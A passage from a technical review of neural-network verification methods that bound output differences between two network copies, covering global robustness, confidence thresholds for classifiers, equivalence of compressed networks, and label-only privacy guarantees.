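The printed equation for the distance has a mistake. It adds 0.4 minus the leading car's speed at every step, which could change the gap by 0.2 in a tenth of a second. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the term should be 0.1 × (the leading car's speed − 0.4). The worst-case response of the corrected system limits the distance error to about 0.14, so the mistake appears to be only in the printed formula.

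The safety proof depends on unproved numbers. The value 0.0730 is the worst error on 100,000 recorded images, and another image could produce a larger one. A bound on the difference between two runs does not rule this out, because both runs may share the same error. Wang and colleagues also estimated the inaccuracy of the vehicle model from simulations. The certificate applies only to images in which every pixel lies within its own lower and upper bounds in the domain X.

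They tested the conclusion in more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with an attack that shifts pixels in the direction that most affects the estimate. With shifts of 2/255, the distance error never exceeded 0.14. At 5/255 the error sometimes exceeded 0.14, but the car stayed safe. At 10/255 about 17 per cent of simulations reached an unsafe state.

### GROCET: no solver, no window

The windowed algorithm returns no result until it has processed the last layer, and its thousands of solver runs do not suit a GPU. GROCET, the differences-only tool of Wang and colleagues, avoids both problems. It carries every neuron's bounds all the way back to the network's input, so it needs no window. It also handles max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several values, by rewriting max(t, r) as r + max(t − r, 0).

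GROCET tightens its bounds by splitting the problem on the sign of Δy at selected ReLUs, which shrinks the trapezoid to a triangle. A multiplier β ≥ 0 enforces the sign. For example, in the half where Δy ≤ 0, adding β·Δy to the output difference never increases it, so the minimum of the sum is a valid lower bound on the difference. GROCET adjusts β by gradient steps to raise this bound. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so a user can stop at any time and keep the best result so far.

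Splitting every sign still doesn't make GROCET complete. Suppose two neurons both compute p + 2 for p between −1 and 1, and the output is the first minus the second. Both neurons are always on, so the output is always 0. Because GROCET ignores activation states, it allows an output difference of δ both before and after the split.

Wang and colleagues reran the three MNIST networks and added two classifiers for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Each cell below gives the values for two of the ten outputs.

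| Network | Hidden neurons | δ | Attack | Windowed algorithm | GROCET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers | 1,416 | 2/255 | 0.347, 0.300 | 0.578, 0.572 (4.8 h) | 0.446, 0.398 (0.3 h) |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 3,872 | 2/255 | 0.453, 0.420 | 0.874, 0.723 (3.3 h) | 0.718, 0.666 (1.3 h) |
| MNIST, 5 layers | 5,824 | 2/255 | 0.519, 0.407 | 1.521, 1.175 (3.5 h) | 1.412, 1.106 (2.8 h) |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 6,352 | 0.001 | 0.817, 0.761 | 291, 292 (5.7 h) | 261, 261 (1 h) |
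| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 10,816 | 0.001 | 1.136, 1.074 | 1,287, 1,241 (31 h) | 848, 867 (28 h) |

GROCET gave tighter bounds and ran faster on every network. On MNIST, its advantage in tightness shrank as the networks grew, from bounds 23 to 30 per cent lower on the smallest to 6 or 7 per cent lower on the largest.

On CIFAR-10 both methods finished, but their bounds were hundreds of times the attack's values and useless in practice. The input change of 0.001 was also tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so two different stored images could never be that close. The windowed algorithm ran here with r = 0, so it relaxed every neuron.

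Because GROCET's bound is a differentiable function of the weights, training can reduce it. Wang and colleagues added the width of the certified range to the training loss and switched off splitting during training. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, the bounds fell from 848 and 867 to 55.8 and 70.0, while test accuracy fell from 75.6 to 69.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect overfitting, because training accuracy rose and the new term had replaced the usual penalty on large weights. On the 4-layer MNIST network, test accuracy rose by about one point and the bounds barely changed.

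### From measuring to repairing

Later verifiers, including RaVeN and the 2026 branch-and-bound method of Fukuda and colleagues, kept the two sloping lines. *REGLO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses difference bounds to change a trained network until it is globally robust.

If a pair of inputs violates the property, then somewhere between the two inputs the network's gradient exceeds ε divided by the diameter of the set of permitted changes. A ReLU network has a constant gradient in each region with fixed activation states, so a mixed-integer program can search one by one for the regions where the gradient is this steep.

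In each such region, REGLO bounds the differences at the last hidden layer with linear inequalities from the interleaved encoding. It then finds the smallest change to the last layer's weights that keeps the output difference within ε in all of these regions. This problem is convex, so every local optimum is global. The activation states of the hidden neurons do not depend on the last layer's weights, so the regions keep their boundaries. In the small network, multiplying both weights of the last neuron by 0.75 lowers the largest output difference from 0.2 to 0.15.

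Repairing one region can make another too steep, so REGLO searches again after each repair. Fu and colleagues state that, for ReLU networks, the method is sound and always finds a repair if one exists. The published procedure limits the number of rounds, however, so a run that reaches the limit while some regions are still too steep does not establish the property.

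## Exact bounds for classifiers and what the activation constraints gain

Bounds on output differences suit a network that estimates a distance. The user of a classifier wants to know whether a perturbation can change the class, and difference bounds settle this only for images where the winning class's lead is too large for the worst-case score changes to overcome. VHAGaR, the verifier that adds dependency constraints between the two network copies, searches directly for class changes. It is sound and, given enough time, exact.

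### Some nearby pair always changes class

If a classifier had to give the same class to any two images at most δ apart, it could only be constant, because small steps connect any image to any other. With δ = 0.1, for example, ten equal steps lead from an image of a 3 to an image of an 8. If the classifier gives these two images different classes, the class changes at some step, and the images before and after that step violate the requirement.

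The argument works only if the perturbation can connect any two images. Blackening one fixed pixel cannot do this, and a network that ignores the pixel would pass. But if the pixel affects the scores at all, blackening it will usually change the predicted class of an image close enough to a class boundary.

Athavale and colleagues (2024) describe two earlier ways around the problem. One adds an extra class, which the network returns when its two highest probabilities are too close. The other compares only inputs whose categorical features agree, which works for fairness but not for small changes to continuous inputs. Athavale and colleagues, like Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, instead require stability only where the network is confident.

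### A threshold on the lead

Let s_c(x) be the score that the network gives class c on image x. VHAGaR defines the confidence in c as the lead over the best rival:

s_c(x) − max s_k(x), where the maximum runs over all classes k other than c.

The lead is positive exactly when the classifier chooses class c. The classifier is robust at threshold τ for class c if every image with a lead of at least τ keeps its class under every permitted perturbation. Raising τ can only reduce the set of images this condition covers, so a classifier robust at one threshold is robust at every higher one. VHAGaR searches for the lowest threshold at which the classifier is robust.

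The small three-ReLU network becomes a classifier if class A has the score x₃ and class B always has the score 0.5. A's lead is then x₃ − 0.5, which never exceeds 0.75. At δ = 0.1 the output changes by at most 0.2, so an input can lose class A only if its lead is at most 0.2. The input p = 2/3, q = 0.6 reaches this limit, with an output of 0.7. Lowering p by 0.1 and raising q by 0.1 reduces the output to 0.5, a tie, so the threshold is 0.2.

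If class B instead has a constant score of 1.1, the lead of A never exceeds 0.15. The input with that lead, p = 1 and q = 0.5, also loses its class when p falls by 0.1 and q rises by 0.1. The threshold is therefore 0.15, which is lower than before but useless, because no input has a larger lead. A threshold has to be compared with the highest lead that any input can reach. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compute this maximum with a separate program and report thresholds as percentages of it.

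### From every pair to the best pair

Applying the definition requires finding the smallest τ for which a condition holds for all images and all perturbations. A mixed-integer solver cannot solve this problem directly, because it searches for one set of values that satisfies finitely many constraints.

The opposite question has the right form. A threshold fails exactly when some image has a lead of at least τ and some permitted perturbation changes its class. The largest failing threshold is thus the highest lead that an image can have and still lose its class, and every threshold above it is safe. For a class c and a target class t, VHAGaR solves the following program:

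maximise τ, subject to

- the equations and ReLU inequalities of both copies, with the second input a permitted perturbation of the first;
- s_c − s_k ≥ τ in the first copy, for every class k other than c;
- ŝ_t − ŝ_k > 0 in the second copy, for every class k other than t.

The lead contains a maximum, but the second line needs no binary variables because the solver can raise τ only up to the smallest of the differences. The third line makes t the winner for the perturbed image. Requiring only that some other class wins would involve a choice among several conditions, so VHAGaR solves one program per target class and takes the largest result. A ten-class network needs nine programs per class, or ninety in all. The separate results are also useful because a user may accept a perturbed dog image being classified as a cat but not as a truck.

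The safe thresholds are those above the largest failing one, so Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen increase that value by the smallest step the computer can represent. The strict inequality in the third line also needs a small numerical margin, because solvers accept only ≤, ≥ and =.

### An interval that closes

A maximisation that stops early still gives the solver's best solution and a proven bound, whereas a yes-or-no verifier that runs out of time returns nothing. Here the best solution is an image whose class changes, so thresholds up to its lead are unsafe. Every image with a lead above the proven bound keeps its class, so only thresholds between that lead and the bound remain undecided.

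The lower number means that at least one image with that lead is vulnerable, not that all images below it are. In practice, a user checks a new image by running the network once and comparing the lead with the upper number, without calling a verifier again.

### A head start from an attack

Solvers are often slow to find good solutions, so VHAGaR obtains one from an attack that runs on graphics processors while the main processors set up the program. An ordinary attack receives an image and looks for a harmful perturbation. Since no image is given here, this attack changes both:

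1. It takes images from a dataset, adds the same number of random ones, and selects 10,000 that the network assigns to class c, with leads spread over a wide range.
2. It adjusts all the images and their perturbations in small gradient steps. These raise the lead of the original while pushing the perturbed version just over the boundary into class t.
3. It keeps the pairs that succeed and passes the highest lead to the solver as a lower bound on τ.

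The bound removes no optimal solution, because a real pair attains it. The solver can use it to discard every branch that cannot do better. In a worked example by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, six images with initial leads from 1 to 6 all move to a lead of 2, the exact optimum.

VHAGaR also uses the successful pairs to choose *hints*, which are starting values for the binary variables. The hint for a neuron's variable is 1 if the neuron is on in more than 95 per cent of the successful images, and 0 if it is off in more than 95 per cent. The solver can change these values, so a bad hint slows it down but cannot make the result wrong.

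### The comparison with Marabou

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested six networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. They set a three-hour limit for each pair of a class and a target class. For comparison, they ran a binary search over thresholds, using Marabou to decide each one.

The average gap between the lower and upper bounds was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, and VHAGaR was 130.6 times faster. The gaps are evidently in raw score units, because converting the percentages in the two main results tables back to scores gives averages of about 1.8 and 170. Such averages give most weight to networks with large scores, and the highest possible lead is 3.3 on one of the networks and 147 on another.

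The figure for Marabou is also a poor measure of how close it came. Its average upper bound exceeds 100 per cent of the highest possible lead in every row, so it certified nothing for a typical class pair. Replacing that bound with 100 per cent would require no computation and would shrink the gap considerably.

Three rows for the 550-neuron MNIST network contain a contradiction. For a patch of up to 3 × 3 pixels at the centre, Marabou's lower bound is 24 per cent, while VHAGaR's upper bound is 13 per cent. A real pair of inputs with a lead of 24 per cent would disprove the 13 per cent bound. The averages may cover different class pairs, or one of the tools may have made an error. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen do not comment on the contradiction.

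Checking only known images would have missed most of the vulnerable ones. Lower bounds computed from 70,000 dataset images were on average 9.2 times smaller than VHAGaR's.

### What the dependency constraints gain

To see what the attack and the dependency constraints contribute to VHAGaR, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen ran it without the attack, and then without the attack or the constraints, which leaves the basic twin encoding with the new objective. The first two rows below are for an MNIST network with 100 neurons, and the others are for the MNIST network with 550. All numbers are averages over class pairs. The percentages are the lower and upper bounds on the threshold, given as one number where they agree.

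| Perturbation | Plain program | With dependency constraints | With the attack too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 1 | 18.5 min, 48% | 8.2 min, 48% | 4.8 min, 48% |
| Brightness, up to 0.1 | 34.6 min, 21% | 18 min, 21% | 9.2 min, 21% |
| Brightness, up to 1 | 91 min, 44–49% | 53 min, 44% | 44 min, 44% |
| Occlusion, 3 × 3 at the centre | 180 min, 4–24% | 0.9 min, 9% | 0.9 min, 9% |
| Patch, up to 3 × 3 at the centre | 180 min, 13–34% | 0.9 min, 13% | 0.7 min, 13% |
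| Translation by 3 pixels each way | 0.5 min, 93% | 0.3 min, 93% | 0.1 min, 93% |

For the occlusion and the patch, the plain program reached its three-hour limit with a gap of about 20 points. Adding the activation constraints closed the gap in less than a minute. For brightness, they cut the solving time by 42 to 56 per cent.

The number of joint activation states explains most of this contrast. Changing a small square of the input leaves most neurons of the first convolutional layer equal in both copies, whereas a brightness change gives only an order between them. The patch row suggests that the equalities matter most, because a patch gains about as much as the occlusion despite giving no order inside its square.

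Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen report that the constraints and the attack together make VHAGaR 78.6 times faster. This is the mean of the six ratios between the table's first and last columns, and it comes almost entirely from two of them, 200 and 257, while the other four lie between 2 and 5. The two large ratios are lower bounds, because the plain program had not finished. The attack alone contributes a factor of 1.7 on average.

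### L∞ perturbations

The ablation doesn't cover L∞ perturbations. These don't determine an order between the copies of an unstable neuron, so the activation constraints should contribute almost nothing there. VHAGaR's L∞ results therefore mainly reflect the basic twin encoding with the attack's starting values. The last column below gives the highest lead among the dataset's images, also as a percentage of the highest possible lead.

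| Network | Neurons | δ | Threshold | Time | Highest lead in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 100 | 0.05 | 57–58% | 3.9 min | 73% |
| | | 0.1 | 80–81% | 0.4 min | 73% |
| | | 0.5 | 99% | 0.1 min | 73% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 23–44% | 180 min | 30% |
| | | 0.1 | 49–59% | 166 min | 30% |
| | | 0.5 | 98% | 1.2 min | 30% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 2,077 | 0.05 | 25% | 4.9 min | 42% |
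| | | 0.1 | 49–50% | 2.4 min | 42% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 30–59% | 178 min | 46% |

At δ = 0.05, the solver did not prove an optimum on the 550-neuron MNIST network, but it did so in under five minutes on an MNIST network almost four times as large. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen do not explain this difference, which shows that the number of neurons alone does not predict solving time. They report no L∞ result for CIFAR-10.

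Problems with larger perturbations were faster to solve. At δ = 0.5 every image can turn into the same uniform grey, so almost any image can lose its class. The search then comes down to finding the most confident image. The threshold is close to the highest possible lead, so the certificate, though exact, excludes nearly every input.

The last column shows how useful the thresholds are for real images. At δ = 0.1 the threshold is above the highest lead in the dataset on all three MNIST networks, so on average no digit in the dataset has a guarantee. At δ = 0.05 some digits have one on the networks with 100 and 2,077 neurons, while the other two intervals are too wide to tell. These are averages over single target classes. A guarantee against every change of class requires the highest of nine thresholds, so it covers even fewer images.

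No experiment compares VHAGaR with the interleaved encoding. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen write that Wang and colleagues' code was not available and that the method was designed for networks in general rather than classifiers. The two techniques are compatible, because the difference constraints hold for every permitted pair and could be added to VHAGaR's program unchanged, but neither group tested the combination. The difference constraints are tightest for L∞ perturbations with a small δ, where the dependency constraints fail.

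### Confidence as a probability

Athavale and colleagues measure confidence by the softmax probability of the winning class. If that probability is above κ, each rival's is below 1 − κ. The winner's lead in score over a rival is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it is greater than ln(κ/(1 − κ)), which is about 2.2 for κ = 0.9. If a lead above τ is enough for safety, then so is a winning probability above 1/(1 + e^−τ).

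The conversion gives very different results for two of VHAGaR's networks at δ = 0.05. On the 100-neuron network, 58 per cent of the highest lead is about 1.9, which corresponds to a probability of 0.87. On the 2,077-neuron network, 25 per cent of the highest lead is about 37, which corresponds to a probability within about 10⁻¹⁶ of 1. That difference is at the limit of ordinary double-precision arithmetic, so a probability threshold could hardly express this guarantee.

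In 2026 Athavale and colleagues proposed a weaker property, which requires the same class only if both inputs are classified with high confidence. Suppose a network classifies a picture as a dog with 95 per cent confidence and a slightly altered copy as a cat with 60 per cent. Only the original definition counts this as a violation at κ = 0.8. The new property suits systems that pass low-confidence cases to a person. VHAGaR's program could express it by replacing > 0 with ≥ τ in the second copy's constraints, which remain linear. For the small classifier with class B at 0.5, this would halve the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1, because the total change of 0.2 must then cover both one class's lead at the first input and the other class's lead at the second.

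Their verifier, TwoSafe, uses zonotopes instead of a mixed-integer program and is sound but incomplete. On a particle-physics classifier with 80 ReLUs, at δ = 0.001 and κ = 0.8, it proved the weaker property in 58 seconds but could not settle the original one in two hours. Athavale and colleagues give 15 ReLUs as the previous state of the art, the size their own Marabou-based method had reached. VHAGaR had already handled much larger networks, though it measured confidence by the lead.

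### Thresholds that no input reaches

A probability threshold can be empty, meaning that no input reaches it, as with the 0.15 threshold of the small classifier. TwoSafe tests the centres of its zonotopes to look for an input that reaches the threshold, and it found one for every benchmark except the ACAS Xu networks. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) reports the lowest safe threshold and marks whether any valid input reaches it. On the Adult census dataset, no valid input did once four bits of each numerical feature could be flipped.

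Even attainable thresholds can be far above the leads found in ordinary data, because they must also hold for inputs that are pure noise. On the 550-neuron MNIST network, a rotation by one degree gives a threshold of 71 to 74 per cent, while no digit in the dataset has a lead above 30 per cent. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call such results counterintuitive, since the rotation is barely visible. The threshold is probably this high because rotation blends neighbouring pixels, which changes noise far more than it changes a smooth pen stroke. Restricting the program to meaningful images would need a formal description of them, which generally does not exist.

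*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by drawing inputs from the data distribution and checking local robustness around each. If a large enough sample contains no violation above a confidence threshold, then with high probability only a small fraction of inputs above that threshold are not robust. The required sample size does not depend on the network or the number of pixels. The method allows only thresholds that enough sampled inputs exceed, so the guarantee cannot hold merely because no inputs exceed the threshold. However, the guarantee permits rare violations and does not cover inputs outside the data distribution.

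## Two different networks: compression, equivalence and training-data changes

Engineers often replace a network with a modified version, made by removing some weights (pruning), rounding its numbers to a few bits (quantisation), or retraining it after deleting a record from the training data. A program with two copies can bound how far the old and new outputs differ on the same input. The first copy has the old weights W and constants b, the second has the new ones, Ŵ and b̂, and the input constraint becomes x̂⁽⁰⁾ = x⁽⁰⁾. The basic twin encoding remains exact, because each copy's equations and binary variables describe its own network. The difference constraints need a new recurrence, since Δy = WΔx holds only for equal weights.

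### Differences that the weights create

Subtracting one network's equation from the other's gives Δy = Ŵx̂ + b̂ − Wx − b. Adding and subtracting Wx̂ turns this into

Δy = W·Δx + (Ŵ − W)·x̂ + (b̂ − b).

The term W·Δx passes on the differences from the previous layer, as before. The rest is difference that the layer adds. When both networks receive the same input, Δx is 0 at the first layer, but (Ŵ − W)·x̂ is generally not. Its size depends on the weight change and on x̂, which ranges over the whole domain. Shrinking the differences therefore requires a smaller weight change or a smaller domain, whereas with one network a smaller δ was enough.

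Suppose compression changes two weights of the small three-ReLU network. The weight of q in y₁ falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the weight of x₁ in y₃ falls from 1 to 0.9. Then Δy₁ = −0.1q, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the second neuron is the same in both networks. At the third neuron,

Δy₃ = Δx₁ − 0.1·x̂₁,

and since x̂₁ lies between 0 and 1.4, Δy₃ lies between −0.24 and 0.1. The true range of the output difference is −0.24 to 0.09. The lower end occurs at p = q = 1, where the outputs are 1 and 0.76.

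This range is not symmetric about zero, because swapping the inputs does not swap the networks, so a solver has to compute both the minimum and the maximum. A neuron can also be unstable in one network and stable in the other before any branching. The two sloping lines that bound Δx remain valid, because they depend only on the ReLU and the range of Δy.

The recurrence helps only if neurons in the same position compute similar values. If we exchange the first two neurons of the small network, along with their outgoing weights, the new network computes the same function, but Δy₁ = −1.5p + 0.5q, which can be as large as 2. This range is wider than that of y₁ itself, so the difference constraints are nearly useless. Pruning, rounding and light retraining usually keep the neurons in place, but training a second network from scratch does not.

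### Deciding whether two networks are equivalent

Two networks are *ε-equivalent* on a domain if their outputs differ by less than ε on every input, and *Top-1 equivalent* if they always choose the same class. Teuber and colleagues credit the Top-1 definition to Kleine Büning and colleagues, who checked equivalence with mixed-integer programs in 2020.

For ε-equivalence, the program maximises the output difference. For Top-1 equivalence, each program searches for an input on which the first network scores class k highest and the second scores class j above k. This takes one program for each ordered pair of classes, or ninety for a ten-class network. If the solver finishes, it decides either property exactly.

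In the worst case, verifying equivalence is as hard as verifying a single network. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that finding a violation of ε-equivalence between two ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed violation can be checked quickly by running both networks on one input. The problem is hard because any standard verification question about a single network can be rewritten as an equivalence question. The proof does this by comparing the network with a modified version whose output differs by at least ε exactly on the inputs that answer the original question. Teuber and colleagues proved the same result for Top-1 equivalence.

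Top-1 equivalence is also rarely true over a large domain. Pruning slightly shifts the boundaries between classes, and the two networks disagree on any input between an old boundary and the new one. Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the original network gives its chosen class a probability of at least κ. They replace this condition with a linear constraint on the corresponding minimum lead in score. The constraint also admits some less confident inputs, so the method is sound but incomplete.

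Their tool, VeryDiff, bounds the differences with zonotopes, as the later TwoSafe does. It has no completeness guarantee, but on pruned particle-physics classifiers its median speedup over α,β-CROWN was more than 300×.

### Rounded weights and rounded activations

Quantisation often rounds the neurons' outputs as well as the weights. Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, present a complete method that bounds the resulting error. They need the recurrence for unequal weights and three additions to it:

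- Each hidden neuron rounds its weighted sum to a multiple of a fixed step, which adds up to half a step to Δy in either direction. In their worked example the step is 0.25, so every hidden neuron adds up to 0.125.
- The quantised neuron cannot exceed the largest number that its bits can represent, so its output is min(max(ŷ, 0), t) for some cap t. A pair of neurons then has 18 possible combinations of stable and unstable states, compared with nine for two ReLUs.
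- The two networks may scale the input differently. In the example, the original network divides a four-bit input by 15 and the quantised one divides it by 16. An input of 9 becomes 0.6 in one and 0.5625 in the other, so Δx is not 0 even at the input.

QEBVerif first bounds the differences between the two networks layer by layer. If these bounds do not prove that the error is small enough, it encodes both networks in a mixed-integer program and solves it with Gurobi. It adds the ranges already found for the hidden neurons' differences as constraints. These ranges hold over the whole input region, so adding them keeps the program exact.

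Zhang and colleagues tested this on 2,700 tasks with a limit of one hour each. Each task was to determine whether the error in the predicted class's score stays below a given bound throughout a small neighbourhood of one input. The layer-by-layer bounds alone settled 60.2 per cent of the tasks. Adding the mixed-integer program raised this to 85.7 per cent. Adding the difference constraints to the program raised it to 88.6 per cent, settling 79 more tasks, about a fifth of those still open. The constraints did not help on every task, which Zhang and colleagues tentatively attribute to heuristics inside Gurobi.

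The largest network in the mixed-integer tests had two hidden layers of 512 neurons. The layer-by-layer difference bounds also ran on a network with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, where they proved 27 of 150 tasks with eight-bit numbers. Subtracting the two networks' separate output ranges proved none, because the resulting range was 226 wide on average, compared with 6.2 for the difference bounds.

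All of these questions are local, and relaxing the two copies separately loses less precision on local questions than over a whole domain. This may be why the difference constraints gained only a few percentage points.

### One network against thousands

Someone who can query a classifier may find out whether a particular person's record was in its training data. *Individual differential privacy* limits this by bounding how much the probability of any answer can change when one record is removed from a given dataset. If every network retrained without one record gives an input the same class as the original network, the answer reveals nothing about any single record and needs no protection.

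*Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen) presents LUCID, a system that computes one confidence threshold τ per class in advance. If the original network's lead for its predicted class is above τ, no retrained network disagrees and LUCID returns that class unchanged. Otherwise it picks a class at random, favouring the predicted one as far as the privacy setting allows. At the strictest setting, all classes are equally likely. The alternative of running every query through all the retrained networks and randomising the answer only when they disagree takes 25 seconds per query on average in the paper's experiments.

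The optimisation resembles VHAGaR's, with retraining in place of an image perturbation. Both networks receive the same input, which may be any point of the domain. The program maximises τ, subject to the first network's lead for class c being at least τ and some other class at least tying with c in the second network. LUCID trains thousands of second networks, one for each record, but solving a separate program for each is too slow. On two test networks, 32 parallel workers finished fewer than 5 per cent of the programs in eight hours.

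LUCID merges the retrained networks into one *hyper-network*, in which each weight is an interval from its smallest to its largest value across the set. The hyper-network covers every retrained network, so any τ that is safe for it is safe for all of them. It also covers networks outside the set, such as those that combine weights from different retrained networks, so the resulting τ can be larger than necessary.

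Since the weights are now unknown, a weighted sum multiplies one unknown by another, and a linear program cannot contain such products. LUCID avoids them by using the fact that its inputs and ReLU outputs are never negative:

b_low + Σ w_low·x̂ ≤ ŷ ≤ b_high + Σ w_high·x̂,

where w_low and w_high are the ends of each weight's interval, and b_low and b_high those of the constant's. For a weight between 1 and 1.1 and x̂ = 0.5, the product lies between 0.5 and 0.55. The inequalities would be wrong for negative inputs. At x̂ = −1, they would require the product to be at least −1 and at most −1.1, which would exclude every real run. Anyone who applies the encoding to data scaled to run from −1 to 1 has to shift the inputs first. An earlier verifier, Sphynx, described in *Verification of Neural Networks Local Differential Classification Privacy* (2023), also relaxed these products, but for local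 robustness questions.

**Matching dependencies.** Next, LUCID applies the recurrence for unequal weights with interval arithmetic, layer by layer, to bound x̂ − x at every neuron. In a worked example, the original neuron computes y = −p + q, and the hyper-network's neuron has a weight between 1 and 1.1 on q and a constant between 0 and 0.1. With q between 0 and 1, Δy lies between 0 and 0.2, and LUCID adds

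x ≤ x̂ ≤ x + 0.2.

Unlike VHAGaR's dependency constraints, which require an order or equal activation states, these *matching dependencies* only limit how far apart the two values can be. They are the older constant bounds on Δx. The sloping lines would be tighter, but Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen judged that they take longer to compute and are not needed here. Like the other difference constraints, the matching dependencies leave the program's optimum unchanged.

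**Relaxing similar neurons.** If the range of x̂ − x is at most 0.01 wide, LUCID replaces the hyper-network neuron's four ReLU inequalities with the triangle relaxation, which removes one binary variable. The original network's matching neuron remains exact. The true and relaxed values of x̂ lie in the same range around x, so the relaxation can shift x̂ by at most 0.01, whatever the triangle's height. Later layers can amplify this error. The relaxation can only raise τ, so LUCID may randomise some answers unnecessarily but still randomises every answer that needs it.

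To reduce the error from merging, LUCID divides the retrained networks into groups with similar weights and gives each group its own hyper-network. In an example with four networks, the merged program gives a threshold of 0.55. Splitting off the fourth network gives 0.52 for it and 0.21 for the other three together. The fourth network's value is exact and the others cannot exceed 0.21, so 0.52 is the answer. In general, LUCID splits the group with the highest threshold and stops when that group contains a single network.

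This search returns the exact threshold if the solver finishes each program and no neuron is relaxed. As tested, LUCID relaxes neurons and limits each program to 40 minutes and the whole search to eight hours, so its thresholds are sound upper bounds.

### What each part of LUCID contributes

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested the parts separately on two networks. One detects spam accounts on Twitter and has two hidden layers of 50 neurons. The other is a convolutional network for census data. Each cell gives the values for the two classes.

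| Version | Spam: threshold | Spam: hours | Census: threshold | Census: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hyper-network | 1.62, 1.49 | 8, 8 | 0.96, 0.58 | 8, 7.5 |
| With matching dependencies | 1.22, 1.20 | 0.18, 0.38 | 0.86, 0.58 | 0.04, 0.04 |
| With dependencies and relaxation | 1.25, 1.26 | 0.17, 0.11 | 0.87, 0.58 | 0.03, 0.04 |
| With dependencies and splitting | 0.46, 0.43 | 4.56, 5.26 | 0.33, 0.24 | 1.65, 4.05 |
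| All parts | 0.51, 0.46 | 1.16, 2.81 | 0.40, 0.36 | 0.76, 0.81 |

The second census class gives the clearest measure of the speedup from the difference constraints. Both versions found a threshold of 0.58, in 7.5 hours without the constraints and in under three minutes with them. For the other three classes, the version without them reached the eight-hour limit, so those speedups are lower bounds. LUCID's setting favours the constraints because the two networks have identical inputs and nearly identical weights, and the domain is wide.

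Splitting lowered the thresholds by about 60 per cent but took hours. Adding relaxation to the split version made it about two to five times faster but raised the thresholds by 7 to 50 per cent. Accuracy at the strictest privacy setting fell by at most 0.2 percentage points, presumably because few test inputs have a lead that falls between the two thresholds.

The main results give different figures for the same two architectures. For example, the spam network's second threshold is 0.54 in the main results and 0.46 in the table above. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen do not explain the difference.

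Computing both thresholds took from 10 minutes to about 12 hours across eleven networks, averaging 4.8 hours. The fully connected networks had 100 to 200 hidden neurons. At the strictest setting, LUCID lost 1.4 percentage points of accuracy on average, compared with 0.12 points for running every retrained network on every query. LUCID then took 0.16 milliseconds per answer.

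## How network size and instability limit the methods

LUCID needed hours for networks with 100 to 200 hidden neurons, while VHAGaR settled some L∞ questions for a network with 2,077 neurons in under five minutes. The number of neurons does not explain these times because the running time of a branch-and-bound search is the number of subproblems multiplied by the time for each one, and network size mainly affects the second factor.

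SABRE, the branch-and-bound verifier of Fukuda and colleagues, solves a linear program for every subproblem. Its average times work out at about 0.7 seconds per subproblem for a network with 305 neurons, 2.4 seconds for 1,034 neurons and 15 seconds for 9,518. The largest network has 31 times as many neurons as the smallest, and each subproblem takes about 21 times as long. But the number of subproblems can double with each additional neuron the solver has to split.

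### Unstable neurons, perturbed inputs and difference bounds

*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* shows that, for single networks, neuron count is a poor predictor of how hard verification will be. On an MNIST classifier with 500 ReLUs, the verifier α,β-CROWN left half of the images undecided with a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. On a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, it decided every image and took about two seconds per image. The larger network's developers had trained it to be easy to verify, and it classifies only 29 per cent of images correctly. On the small network, raising the limit from 10 to 2,000 seconds increased the share of images proved robust only from 33 to 40 per cent.

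Fukuda and colleagues measured how the number of unstable neurons depends on the share of the input that may change, counting a neuron once for each copy in which it is unstable. They used a fully connected MNIST network whose two copies had 2,068 neurons in total. When an eighth of the pixels could change, 17 neurons were unstable on average, and SABRE solved 41 of 45 problems. The average rose to 36 for a quarter of the pixels, 83 for half and 406 for all of them, and SABRE solved 40, 35 and 24 of 45 problems respectively.

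The other pixels must have kept the values of the original image, because a neuron's stability depends on the range of y over the domain, not on the distance between the two inputs. So perturbing fewer pixels also shrank the domain. But in VHAGaR's occlusion problems, the untouched pixels can take any value, so most neurons remain unstable and the saving comes from equal activation states.

Wider difference bounds make the unstable neurons cause more branching, because the error of the two sloping lines grows with the range of Δy. The solver only has to remove enough of this error to decide whether the property holds. For the small three-ReLU network at δ = 0.1, the relaxed interleaved program bounds the output difference by 0.25, while the true maximum is 0.2. The solver can therefore prove ε = 0.25 without branching, but it has to branch to prove ε = 0.2.

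### Splitting on states or on signs

A solver can split a problem on a neuron's activation state in one copy of the network. Once it has fixed the state in both copies, Δx is exactly Δy, −y, ŷ or 0. No relaxed ReLU remains after it has fixed both states for every unstable neuron, so the linear program is then exact. Each branch needs at most two splits per unstable neuron, so the search is complete.

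SABRE splits on the sign of Δy instead. The constraints on Δx become 0 ≤ Δx ≤ Δy when Δy ≥ 0, and Δy ≤ Δx ≤ 0 when Δy ≤ 0. If the range of Δy is symmetric about zero, the two resulting triangles together have half the area of the trapezoid they replace.

On the small network, one such split is enough. Suppose Δy₁ ≥ 0. Then Δx₁ ≤ Δy₁, and the lower line at the other neuron still gives Δx₂ ≥ (Δy₂ − 0.15)/2. Therefore

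Δy₃ = Δx₁ − Δx₂ ≤ Δy₁ − (Δy₂ − 0.15)/2 = 1.25Δp + 0.075 ≤ 0.2.

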